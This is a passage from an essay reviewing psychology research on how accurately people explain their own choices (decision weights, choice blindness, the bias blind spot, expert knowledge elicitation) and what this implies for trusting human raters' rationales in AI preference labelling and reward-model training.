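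People were much less accurate about their methods, and this question is closer to the older one. Their accuracy of 35 to 47 percent was well above the one in six expected from random guessing, but more than half the deciders were wrong about at least one shortcut. Some of these apparent errors must come from the fitted models, which did not always identify the method correctly even for simulated choosers.

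Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three of them made. Senior faculty were further off than graduate students, with an average prediction of 0.32. But the group's prediction that 36 percent of deciders would name their methods correctly was almost exactly right. The experts seem to have underestimated specifically how well people know their weights.

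Individual deciders' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Differences in choice method, model fit and understanding of the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. Scores on tests of attention and reasoning, self-reported experience with such choices, and self-rated insight did not predict accuracy after correction for the number of comparisons. Each person's accuracy score was a correlation over only nine attributes, and this noisy measure makes any real relationship harder to detect. Even so, the result gives developers no basis for selecting raters by their self-rated insight.

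### Whether observers could do as well

Deciders could have inferred their weights afterward from what they had chosen, so Morris and colleagues used a stricter observer comparison than Nisbett and Bellows had. Each observer watched all 100 of one decider's choices, pressed the same buttons, and then answered the same questions about how the decider had chosen. Only observers earned more money for accurate answers.

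The deciders' average correlation was still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were also more likely to identify the whole method correctly. Judging by the observers' score for homes, an outsider can learn a lot from choices alone. For films, the deciders' reports explained about five times as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' did.

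This is good evidence that deciders knew something the observers did not, but that knowledge need not have come from introspection on the choices. A person may have known for years that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues tried to test such explanations, and found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers who resembled their deciders demographically did no better than other observers. Neither result is decisive. Two women of the same age and race, for example, can easily differ about small homes. Nisbett and Wilson suggested having deciders predict their weights in advance. If those predictions were as accurate as reports made afterward, the deciders' advantage could come from what they already knew about themselves. A developer who only wants accurate weights could use either kind of knowledge.

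### Choosing a school

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Participants chose 14 times among three hypothetical high schools, which differed on seven attributes such as graduation rate, average admissions test score and the percentage of minority students. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

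The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.52 in a general online sample of 191 people and 0.54 among 202 parents of high school-aged children. It was 0.48 in another sample when Cash and Oppenheimer replaced four attributes with others, including crime rate and emotional support. Across all the studies, they estimated that people would have picked a different school in 16 to 21 percent of choices if they had used their reported weights instead of their fitted ones.

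The figures 0.52 and 0.80 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that people understand their choices of home better than their choices of school. Morris and colleagues correlated weights across attributes within each person, which shows whether people knew which attributes mattered more to them. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated weights across people, one attribute at a time, which shows whether the people who report giving graduation rate more weight than others do really give it more. If everybody cared most about size and least about traffic, and everybody said so, the first kind of correlation would be high, but there would be almost no differences between people for the second to measure.

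Fourteen choices are also too few to estimate one person's weights well, so Cash and Oppenheimer used a method that draws partly on everyone else's choices. To see how high the correlation between reported and estimated weights could be, they simulated people who chose exactly according to the participants' reported weights. The correlation averaged 0.79 for the simulated people in the first study, compared with 0.52 for the real participants. The gap is evidence of imperfect self-knowledge, but it probably overstates the problem, because the simulated people never chose carelessly.

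In the last of these studies, with 998 participants, four of the five groups also saw an overall grade for each school from an invented rating service. In all four, the grade's average fitted weight (about 12 to 17 percent) was higher than the average weight people reported giving it (about 6 to 12 percent). People may not have realized how much they relied on someone else's rating, or may not have wanted to say so. But some of the difference may come from the calculation, because the fitted weight was based on the gap between the grades a person liked most and least, and random error tends to widen a small gap.

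I would be inclined to treat both sets of results as showing substantial but imperfect knowledge.

### Why the stocking study can also be right

These findings conflict with the broadest claim in Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper, that observers can explain a person's judgments about as well as she can, but not with the finding that shoppers wrongly denied that the stockings' position influenced their choices. The deciders had to look at size and kitchen quality in a table to choose, while the shoppers probably never treated position as a consideration. Deciders also saw each attribute change over 100 choices, so they could notice how their preferences changed with it, whereas each shopper saw only one arrangement of stockings.

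Morris and colleagues also randomized which home appeared on which side, and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80 percent of the time. This makes sense for estimating how much people cared about size or traffic, but it meant the study could not show whether people know when a home's position has swayed them.

Other features of the design probably helped people report accurately. The instructions told deciders at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Morris and colleagues also excluded about a fifth of the deciders they recruited, for reasons such as inattention, misunderstanding the questions or giving incoherent answers about which attributes they liked. They acknowledge that influences may be harder to notice when nobody lists the attributes, and that in social choices people may prefer not to know or admit their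 biases.

Morris and colleagues also analyzed only deciders' ratings of attributes the researchers had listed. Deciders first described their choices in their own words, but the study did not analyze those descriptions. A rater who writes a rationale has to choose what to mention. The study shows that people can often say how much a listed attribute mattered, but it is weaker evidence that they would have mentioned it unprompted.

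An investigator's list of considerations can also leave out the one that most influenced the judgments. The invented rater described earlier reported weights of 50, 30 and 20 for accuracy, clarity and length, but her fitted weights were 20, 10 and 70. If the investigator had asked only about accuracy and clarity, and length varied independently of both, her reported weights, rescaled to add up to 100, would be about 63 and 38, and her fitted weights about 67 and 33. Her self-knowledge would look excellent, although length mattered more to her choices than accuracy and clarity together.

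## Explaining a choice one did not make

Comparisons between reported and fitted weights all depend on an investigator's model of how a person chooses. Choice blindness experiments need no such model. In these, an experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for another, then asks the person to explain the choice.

### The face experiment

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, each with a card showing the other face hidden behind it. When the participant pointed at a face, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, covering the chosen card with his sleeve. The participant picked up the swapped card about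 two seconds after last seeing the faces and immediately explained the choice.

Each participant judged 15 pairs of faces. The experimenter swapped the faces on the 7th, 10th and 14th trials, and asked for reasons on these and on three trials without a swap. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some could take as long as they liked. Johansson and colleagues used two sets of faces for the swaps. Independent judges had given the pairs in one set an average similarity rating of 5.7 out of 10, and the pairs in the other 3.4.

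Excluding two participants who saw through a clumsily performed trick left 354 swaps for analysis. People noticed 46 of these (13 percent) at the time, where any sign that something had gone wrong counted as noticing. Even people with unlimited time and the less similar faces noticed no more than 27 percent. Unlimited time helped people notice the swaps, but the similarity of the faces made no significant difference.

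When an interviewer questioned participants afterward, more of them said they had noticed a swap. The interviewer began by asking what they thought of the experiment and ended by revealing the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed could pick out the swapped pictures. Johansson and colleagues counted correct picks even from people who also picked ordinary pictures, and still found that people had noticed at most 26 percent of the swaps. The interviewer had also described such an experiment as a hypothetical, and 84 percent of the participants who noticed no swaps had said they would have noticed.

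Johansson and colleagues then compared the explanations people gave after a swap with those they gave for choices they had actually made. Coders who did not know which were which scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores did not differ significantly. The explanations also did not differ in length or in how often people could give no reason. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5 percent of those explanations.

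The explanations were very short, which makes this similarity less striking. They averaged 33 characters on ordinary trials and 38 after a swap, or roughly half a dozen words. Explanations that short have little room to differ, even if people arrive at them in quite different ways.

The content of the explanations is better evidence. Some people praised a feature that only the face they were holding had, such as dark hair after they had picked a blond woman. Others praised a feature of the face they had originally picked, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling. The coders had to agree unanimously before an explanation counted as either kind. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", fitted both faces and could even have been true reports of the original choice.

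Johansson and colleagues describe what they call a radical reading, in which the similarity casts doubt on ordinary explanations too and confabulation might be the norm. They present this as a possibility, not a result. They also had no way to sort the ordinary explanations into true and false ones, because on those trials participants were holding the picture they had actually chosen.

A swap can also change what people remember choosing. *Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006) describes a computer version in which participants later saw all the pairs again and tried to recall their choices. After a swap, they tended to remember preferring the picture they had received. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) summarizes earlier studies as showing that this kind of false feedback can also shift people's later preferences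 toward the option they rejected.

### Jam, tea and moral opinions

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tested whether faces are a special case by asking 180 shoppers at a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell. For each shopper, they swapped either the jams or the teas, using jars with a lid at each end and a different variety in each half. One experimenter quietly turned both jars over while the other talked to the shopper. When shoppers whose jams had been swapped took a second taste of the one they preferred and explained their choice, they were actually tasting the other jam.

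Shoppers objected to about 14 percent of the swaps at the time, for both jam and tea. Hall and colleagues also counted shoppers who claimed afterward to have noticed and those who only said the second sample seemed stronger or sweeter, which brought the total to about a third. Shoppers noticed more often when the two products were very different, but they noticed fewer than half of the swaps even between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam.

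The shoppers seem to have been able to tell the products apart. They rated the ease of doing so at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea, and those who had missed a swap gave much the same ratings as those who had not had one. Half the shoppers knew that they would take home the product they chose, but they were no better at noticing swapped jam, and they noticed only 20 percent of the tea swaps, compared with 46 percent among shoppers who expected no gift. Hall and colleagues suggest that the gift may have made people less willing to complain, but they think it more likely that some shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed when they hadn't.

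Moral opinions seem a harder test, since people might be expected to know their own views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to reverse some of the positions they had just taken. Participants did not notice most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of two. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

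People noticed swaps more often in studies of moral and political attitudes than in the face and jam studies. A later review of this work puts detection at the time at between a third and a half for these attitudes. Detection also varies with smaller changes in the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants noticed 34 percent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 percent of swaps between sad ones. Choice blindness therefore has no general rate, and the 13 percent detection rate from the first experiment is a poor guide to other tasks.

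### Swapped judgments of AI answers

In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026), Wu applied the method to the kind of judgment that produces preference labels. Fifty raters, recruited through the website Prolific, each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. On ten of the 20 trials, raters then had to justify their choice on a page that showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." On four of those ten, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

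Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went undetected (95 percent confidence interval, 86.2 to 94.2 percent). That interval treats the swaps as independent, but all 18 objections came from 11 raters, while the other 39 missed all four of theirs. Allowing for this would widen the interval, but its lower end would not fall below 80 percent.

The figure partly reflects a strict definition of noticing. In the face experiment, any sign of trouble counted. Wu counted only explicit statements that the displayed answer was not the one the rater had picked, so a rater who simply criticized the answer counted as having missed the swap. Nine raters who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward. With them included, 40 percent of raters showed some awareness that something was wrong.

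Language models then sorted the justifications by which answer each drew on, without information on whether Wu had counted the swap as detected. Wu checked the results by hand, and a further review by other models changed 13.

| What the justification did | Number | Share of swaps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Objected that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Followed the original answer | 69 | 34.5% |
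| Followed the answer shown | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too general to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case where the justification fit the answer shown rather than the one chosen, a rater compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that discussed Venus. The page then displayed the other, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised it for giving "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

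Clear cases like this one make up only 42 of the 182 undetected swaps, or 23 percent. In 69 others, raters described the answer they had picked, although a different one was on the screen. Wu interprets this as implicit detection of the swap. A more mundane explanation is that these raters did not reread the page and wrote from memory. Either way, their justifications drew on something they remembered about the answer they had chosen. This counts against the idea that raters simply make up reasons from whatever is in front of them, though it doesn't establish that the remembered feature drove the choice.

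Wu acknowledges that the sample is small and that the sorting needs more human checking. The page also differed from professional rating tools, which often keep both answers in view while the rater writes, presumably making the rater much harder to fool.

Wu also told fifteen language models acting as judges that they had picked the answer they had actually rejected. Nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time.

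### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In another experiment, Wu tested how wrong preference labels affect reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from the same collection, randomly reversed between 0 and 50 percent of the labels, and trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion) on the results. Wu measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred, and the reward signal, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

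Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by 4.5. The reward signal shrank much faster, falling to half its original size when about 16 percent of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and about 33 percent for Gemma.

This pattern follows fairly directly from how these models learn. Suppose that a share p of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and that someone reverses a random share s of the labels. The share of labels that favor A becomes

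p′ = s + (1 − 2s)p

If 90 percent of raters prefer A and 20 percent of labels are reversed, p′ is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The reward model is trained to make the gap between the two scores equal to the log-odds, ln(p′ / (1 − p′)). The reversed labels reduce this gap from about 2.2 to about 1.0, but A still gets the higher score. The labels carry no information only when s = 0.5, because every p′ is then one half.

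Wu treats the steady accuracy as a sign that a standard check misses the damage. That is only partly right, because halving every gap would leave the ranking of answers unchanged. But with 10 percent of labels reversed, the model ranked 11 percent of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Most of these changes must have canceled out, with some pairs going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

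Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on clean labels. The benefit of picking fell as corruption rose and disappeared at 50 percent, as expected when labels are random, even though the corrupted models gave their own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Reversing the labels on the closest 30 percent of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the clearest 30 percent left it largely intact. If raters' errors cluster on close pairs, tests that corrupt labels at random will understate the harm those errors do.

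Wu further argues that corrupted reward models fall back on length, but the evidence is less clear than the main text suggests. The main text describes the correlation between an answer's length and its score as rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at 50 percent corruption, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation and the 0.16 is a different kind. In the appendix, the correlation that starts at 0.16 rises to 0.29 at 30 percent corruption, then drops to 0.15 at 50 percent.

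A larger gap separates this experiment from the one with human raters, because Wu chose the corruption rates rather than deriving them from the raters' behavior. In the swap experiment, each rater had already made a choice before the wrong answer appeared, so the swap affected the justification but not the label. The fact that raters missed 91 percent of swaps therefore does not mean that 91 percent of labels, or any particular share of them, are wrong. Measuring how unstable the labels are would require showing the same raters the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

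### Noticing without saying so

All these detection rates depend on people speaking up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. They asked 41 people to guess which of two color photographs had the higher rating in a competition, and a computer swapped the pictures on 8 of 30 trials. The picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before people explained their choice.

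Participants spoke up about 56 percent of the swaps. After learning about the trick, they looked through all 30 pairs and identified 84 percent of the swapped ones, wrongly picking about 3 percent of the others. The ten people who had said nothing during the experiment identified as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People who had spoken up only some of the time often explained their silence by saying that they must have pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake.

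Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after swapped pictures than after ordinary ones, even on trials where the participant said nothing. This helps answer the worry that people only worked out afterward which pictures they would never have chosen. But pupils can respond without the person being aware, so the measurement alone does not show that people consciously noticed the swap. There were only 16 usable trials on which people neither spoke up nor identified the swap later, too few to determine whether their pupils reacted.

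This is strong evidence of silent noticing in this experiment, but it is less clear how much of the original effect it explains. Eight swaps gave people more chances to become suspicious than three, and they spoke up more often as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 said anything at the first swap, which is closer to the older results, although 31 later identified it. Grassi and colleagues also report silent noticing in a second experiment with black-and-white faces. However, after the shoppers in the jam study learned about the trick, they had a chance to say that they had noticed it, and most did not. Hall and colleagues add that participants were often astonished to learn what had happened.

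People may also stay silent because they trust the experimenter more than themselves. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making the experimenter look incompetent to some students. Students chose between faces on a computer, which displayed a fake Windows error partway through. An actor playing a researcher then fixed it either confidently or while admitting he lacked the skills. Of the students who had met the incompetent researcher, 44 percent reported the next swap, compared with 11 percent of those who had met the competent one and 13 percent of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the difference was no longer significant.

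Two further experiments produced the same short-lived effect with subtler cues. In one, an actor in the waiting room criticized the laboratory, and in the other, 442 people online read different welcome messages. The online participants who expected less competence also complained slightly more often about pictures that no one had swapped. This suggests that the cue made people readier to report a problem, not just better at noticing swaps. Marchant and colleagues propose that a swap produces a faint sense of error, which people report only if it is strong enough to overcome their belief that experimenters don't make mistakes.

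Politeness alone doesn't convincingly explain these results. In the first two experiments, students could report a swap by clicking a button labeled "I chose the other card," which is much easier than contradicting someone face to face, but most didn't click it. Detection stayed below 50 percent in every condition. How people are questioned may matter more. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Petitmengin and others in which detection rose from 33 to 80 percent after an interview designed to help people recall making the choice.

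A third possibility is that people don't much mind which option they get. One of Grassi and colleagues' participants called a choice "a 50:50 decision," and people who were more confident in their choice were more likely to report a swap. Indifference is also compatible with the finding that people detected swaps equally often for similar and dissimilar faces, because the judges had rated the faces for resemblance, and two women who look nothing alike can be equally attractive. In the jam study, shoppers who noticed a swap had rated the two jams further apart than those who missed it, but the ratings for tea showed no such difference.

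If people were nearly indifferent between the two options, it would be understandable that they accept the one they rejected, since they might well have picked it on another day. But their explanation would still not be true if it cited something that only the rejected option contains.

### What swaps imply about ordinary explanations

Someone who silently notices that she picked the other photograph, and obligingly finds something nice to say about this one, is not confabulating, because she doesn't believe her own account. She is more like Swati, the shopper who offered a justification when somebody asked for one. Of the ten participants who silently noticed in Grassi and colleagues' study, eight said they had given reasons for the pictures they were shown. But whether or not people notice, the results support the narrower conclusion that people can explain a choice fluently and specifically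 when the feature they cite played no part in it.

The swap experiments do not support the more radical reading. Suppose that people explain every choice by looking at the option in front of them and naming its most appealing feature. After a swap, they would praise an option they did not choose. On an ordinary trial, they would be looking at the option they did choose, and its most appealing feature may well be what drew them to it. This habit might yield a true explanation for 70 out of 100 ordinary choices, or for 10. In either case, the explanations would sound the same as those given after a swap, so comparing the two kinds cannot show which figure is more accurate.

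Estimating that figure requires separate evidence about what drove the ordinary choices. The studies of reported and fitted weights provide some of this evidence, but only for choices between options with listed attributes. They don't cover a rater who has a text box and a single pair of answers.

The swaps make it less useful to check a rationale by seeing whether it fits the answer it accompanies, because a rationale can fit an answer the rater didn't choose. Suppose a reviewer received the answer about the brightest object in the sky, along with the rater's note praising that claim. The two would match, and nothing in the note would show that the rater had picked the answer about Venus.

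## Why people trust their own account of themselves

If a reviewer can't tell from a rater's note what drove her choice, he could ask her whether the answer's length influenced her. She would probably say no and mean it. How reliable her denial is depends partly on how people reach such conclusions about themselves.

The bias blind spot is people's tendency to see bias in others more than in themselves. The psychologist Emily Pronin, who introduced the term with two colleagues, attributes it largely to what she calls the introspection illusion. When people judge themselves, they rely too heavily on the thoughts, feelings and motives they find by looking inward, but they give other people's thoughts less weight when judging those people.

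*The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) offers an explanation for the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Someone who wonders whether she was biased searches her mind for a biased thought or motive. She usually finds none, because most biases are unconscious, and she may even remember trying to be fair. She concludes that she was not biased. When she judges somebody else, such as a student who failed a test and complains that it was unfair, she goes by his behavior. If he describes his thoughts to her, she gives them little weight.

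### Rating oneself and others

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American, with average ratings of 5.31 and 6.75 on a 9-point scale. Because Stanford students might have good grounds to think they reason better than the average American, 30 students in the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85) and statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. A survey of 76 airport travelers, who compared themselves with other travelers there that day, found a similar gap.

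The students thought other people were more biased than themselves, but they did not claim to be free of bias, since a rating of 5 on the scale meant "somewhat."

This result has held up well. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) report in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* that Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the 2002 effects in 2021 in a series of preregistered experiments, for which they recorded their plans before collecting data. In Mandel and colleagues' own research, 653 adults rated themselves, on average, as less prone than others to each of 14 biases. Their ratings averaged 4.20 for themselves and 4.73 for others on a 7-point scale. The researchers found the same gap among 404 people who rated themselves and others at separate points in the session.

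The 14 descriptions came from a scale that Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues built in *Bias Blind Spot* (2015) to measure how much people differ in this tendency. A person's score is her rating of the average American minus her rating of herself, averaged over the 14 biases. Among 661 online participants, the mean score was 1.48, and 85 percent scored above zero by at least a marginally significant amount. Only one person scored significantly below zero. When 83 people from an earlier sample took the test again eight days later, their two scores correlated at 0.80, so the tendency seems fairly stable. People with larger blind spots also gave less weight to advice and benefited less from training meant to reduce a bias.

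### Denying a bias after reading about it

Any one of these people could be right that she is less biased than average, so Pronin and colleagues also asked people about judgments they had just made.

In one study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. On the next page they read that 70 to 80 percent of people consistently do this. They were then asked how they would score on the most accurate and objective measures available. Of the 79, only 19 (24 percent) expected less flattering results, while 63 percent stood by their ratings and 13 percent said they had been too modest.

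The study can't establish that each of the 60 students who did not back down was denying a bias they had just shown, though the result is often described that way. Pronin and colleagues assume that about half of the 91 students, or 46, really were better than average. Even if all 46 were among the 60, at least 14 of the 60 were wrong, but the study can't identify which ones.

In their next study, the experimenters controlled the source of the bias by assigning test scores at random. Twenty pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and one member of each pair received a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did. All the students then read that some people think better of tests they do well on, and rated how much the scores had affected their own opinion of the test and their partner's.

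In the 15 pairs, people rated the influence on their partners at 4.30 out of 7 and on themselves at 3.57. Nearly all of the difference came from the high scorers, who gave 5.00 for their partners and 3.67 for themselves. The low scorers gave 3.60 and 3.40. A second question, about a "self-protective" tendency, produced no significant difference. The high scorers apparently recognized bias more easily in a low scorer's criticism of the test than in their own praise for it. But 3.57 is close to the middle of the scale, so on average people admitted to some influence on themselves.

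### Letting observers hear the thoughts

People might see less bias in themselves simply because they know their own thoughts and observers don't. *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) tested this by sharing people's thoughts with observers. As Pronin's review describes the experiment, every test-taker received a low score on a social intelligence test, thought aloud about the test's validity, and then rated it. Observers saw the score and the rating, and half of them also heard a recording of the test-taker's thoughts.

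Observers saw more bias in the test-takers than the test-takers saw in themselves, whether or not the observers heard a recording of the test-takers' thoughts. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers had voiced any awareness that they might be biased. The test-takers apparently took this lack of biased thoughts as a sign that they had been fair, but observers who heard the same thoughts did not. A second experiment, in which people rated their own traits, gave the same result. Most people in another group judged the recordings genuine, so the observers probably weren't ignoring them out of distrust.

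The recordings did not fully equalize what the two sides knew, since a test-taker may have spotted a flaw in the test and not mentioned it aloud. Another of Pronin and Kugler's studies avoids this problem because nobody had any private information. Students read about a roulette wheel that had landed on red four times in a row and chose whether being biased in that situation would mean thinking that black must be due or placing a large bet on black. When the gambler was "you," 68 percent chose the thought, compared with 42 percent when the gambler was someone called Linda.

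Pronin also concludes that people disregard their own behavior. Observers attributed more bias to test-takers who criticized the test more harshly, with a correlation of 0.48, while the correlation for test-takers judging themselves was a nonsignificant 0.17. I think this is weak evidence, because with 27 test-takers, 0.17 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.52, which includes the observers' 0.48. Harsh criticism is also an unreliable sign of bias, since some test-takers may have had good objections.

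In another experiment, students at a selective American university read about a plan to deduct 20 percent from the admissions scores of applicants from the Northeast. All the materials were on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the color had been irritating people. Northeastern students who could blame their irritation on the paper rated themselves as less biased than those who could not. The remark had no effect on students from elsewhere, who had less reason to be irritated. This is direct evidence that people use their feelings to judge whether they are biased, although the effect was barely statistically significant.

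In the second experiment, Pronin and Kugler had students read an article about unconscious influences on behavior and the limits of introspection. In what seemed to be a separate study, these students then rated themselves as no less biased than their classmates, while students who had read an unrelated article showed the usual blind spot and rated themselves as less biased. This fits Pronin's theory, but the article described everyone as unaware of such influences, and the students may simply have applied that description to themselves. The experiment also did not test whether they became better at recognizing which of their judgments were biased. They might only have started blaming influences that had no effect, as the students who heard the power saw did.

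### Other explanations

Self-flattery doesn't seem to explain this trust well, even though bias is usually considered a fault and most people like to think well of themselves. The Stanford students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long a task will take (5.68 against 5.05), though the difference was not statistically significant. People may admit these faults because they notice them in themselves, if only afterward. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots were more likely to overrate themselves at easy tasks, but also more likely to underrate themselves at difficult ones, which self-flattery would not explain.

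Self-flattery probably still plays a part. In the airport survey, the gap correlated more strongly with how bad a bias makes someone look (0.70) than with how hard it is to notice in oneself (0.42). Most of the biases that were hard to notice were also embarrassing, so Pronin and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They concluded that both contribute.

Mandel and colleagues suggest that the gap between how biased people rate themselves and how biased they rate others may come largely from the wording of the surveys. A participant reads that people show a certain bias, then rates how strongly the average person shows it. She may just repeat what she has read, but feel free to answer differently about herself. In their first experiment, 74 percent of participants rated others above the middle of the scale, and 50 percent rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more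 than ratings of others.

Neither finding is strong support. The first nearly restates the blind spot, and almost any theory would predict the second, that people differ more from one another than their estimates of an average person do. The survey's wording also can't easily explain why the gap disappeared for procrastination, which was described in the same way.

Mandel and colleagues make a better point about the first Stanford survey, in which students also rated one of their parents, generally as no more biased than themselves. This fits the theory about wording, because the description was about people in general. It is harder to explain with the introspection theory, because students can't observe their parents' thoughts any more than they can other people's. Pronin and colleagues thought the students were reluctant to say they were less biased than a family member.

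Mandel and colleagues also asked people how they had arrived at their ratings. Pronin and Kugler had found that people reported relying more on a person's thoughts when judging themselves, and more on how people generally behave when judging others. In the new study, people reported considering their own thoughts about as much as other people's (4.38 and 4.35 out of 7), and they reported relying more on general behavior in both cases. How much more people relied on introspection for themselves than for others explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the size of the blind spot, which counts against introspection as the main cause. But both studies depended on people's reports of how they had made a judgment, and those reports may be inaccurate.

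It is well established that people see less bias in themselves than in others. The introspection illusion seems to be one cause, but it's unclear how much it contributes.

### Whether people who feel less biased are less biased

In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich tested whether people who rated themselves as least biased were usually right. They used biases in reasoning, such as judging a decision by how it turned out. According to Mandel and colleagues' summary of the results, the size of a person's blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased she was on the tasks, and people who scored higher on measures of thinking ability had somewhat larger blind spots.

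Mandel and colleagues found much the same. Blind spots had a correlation of 0.20 with cognitive ability in both experiments. Among the six biases they tested, only the halo effect showed a relationship between a person's blind spot and actual bias. In the halo effect, one good quality, such as an attractive face, improves the impression of someone's other qualities. People who claimed the greatest advantage over others on this bias did show less of it. The study used only one short task per bias, so it could have missed modest relationships for the other five.

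Scopelliti and colleagues found small correlations with ability in the opposite direction, including −0.23 with a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The relationship with ability therefore seems weak, and its direction is uncertain. For a developer, the more useful finding is that a rater's belief that she is less biased than others is weak evidence that she is. Choosing more intelligent raters would probably not change this.

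### How much a denial is worth

People can reasonably give more weight to their own introspection where it is accurate. In Morris and colleagues' study, an observer who dismissed a decider's report as an illusion would have lost useful information. By contrast, students in a 1994 study by Buehler and others, cited by Pronin, were too optimistic about when they would finish projects such as an honors thesis, because they focused on their good intentions. They predicted other people's completion times more accurately, and their own predictions improved when the researchers told them to consider their past behavior. So researchers have to check each domain separately to show that people trust their introspection too much there.

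For the rater who denies that length influenced her, what matters is how likely she would have been to notice such an influence. Call this probability d. Suppose that the reviewer starts out thinking there is an even chance that length drove the choice, and that the rater honestly reports an influence whenever she notices one and never reports one that was absent. After she denies it, the probability that length drove her choice is

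Pr(length was a driver | denial) = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

If the rater would notice the influence 80 percent of the time, her denial lowers the probability that it was present from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If she would notice it only 10 percent of the time, her denial lowers the probability only to about 47 percent. The size of a home is probably closer to the first case, and the position of a pair of stockings closer to the second. We don't know where length falls between them, and it may depend on whether the rater thinks of length as something to judge.

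The calculation already assumes that the rater is sincere, so her sincerity doesn't make her denial stronger evidence. Her confidence would do so only if confident people were better at noticing what influenced them, and in Morris and colleagues' study self-rated insight did not predict accuracy. Her denial is therefore weak evidence that her rationale is accurate, unless there is independent reason to think she would have noticed the influence.

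The reviewer should not trust his own suspicions much either. If he concludes that she picked the longer answer because of its length, he is judging her by her behavior, as the observers judged the test-takers. According to Pronin, people often exaggerate the biases of others. The longer answer may also have been the more accurate one.

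## What experts can say and what they can do

Another way to check an explanation is to use it. If a specialist's stated rules cover everything that drives her decisions, anyone who follows them should reach the same decisions. Builders of expert systems ran this test on specialists in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs solve problems in a narrow field using specialists' knowledge, usually written as if-then rules. If the specialist leaves something out, the program has no other source for it.

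Experts ought to do well at this. They have made the same kind of judgment thousands of times, and many of them teach it.

### From a specialist's rule to a working program

Feigenbaum (1977), whose group at Stanford University had developed several programs that rely on specialist knowledge, called acquiring that knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building them. He wrote in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that much of what experts know stays private because they are unable to share it, not because they are unwilling. He thought a second person could still uncover it by taking the expert through many specific cases.

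His example is PUFF, a program that diagnoses lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers worked with a lung specialist in San Francisco on 100 cases and ended up with 55 rules, none of which appeared in a medical textbook. According to one rule, there is strong evidence of emphysema if a patient meets four conditions:

- the airways are at least mildly obstructed
- the lungs are at least mildly impaired in passing gas into the blood
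- total lung capacity is at least 110 percent of the predicted value
- the share of air left in the lungs after breathing out is at least 10 points above the predicted value

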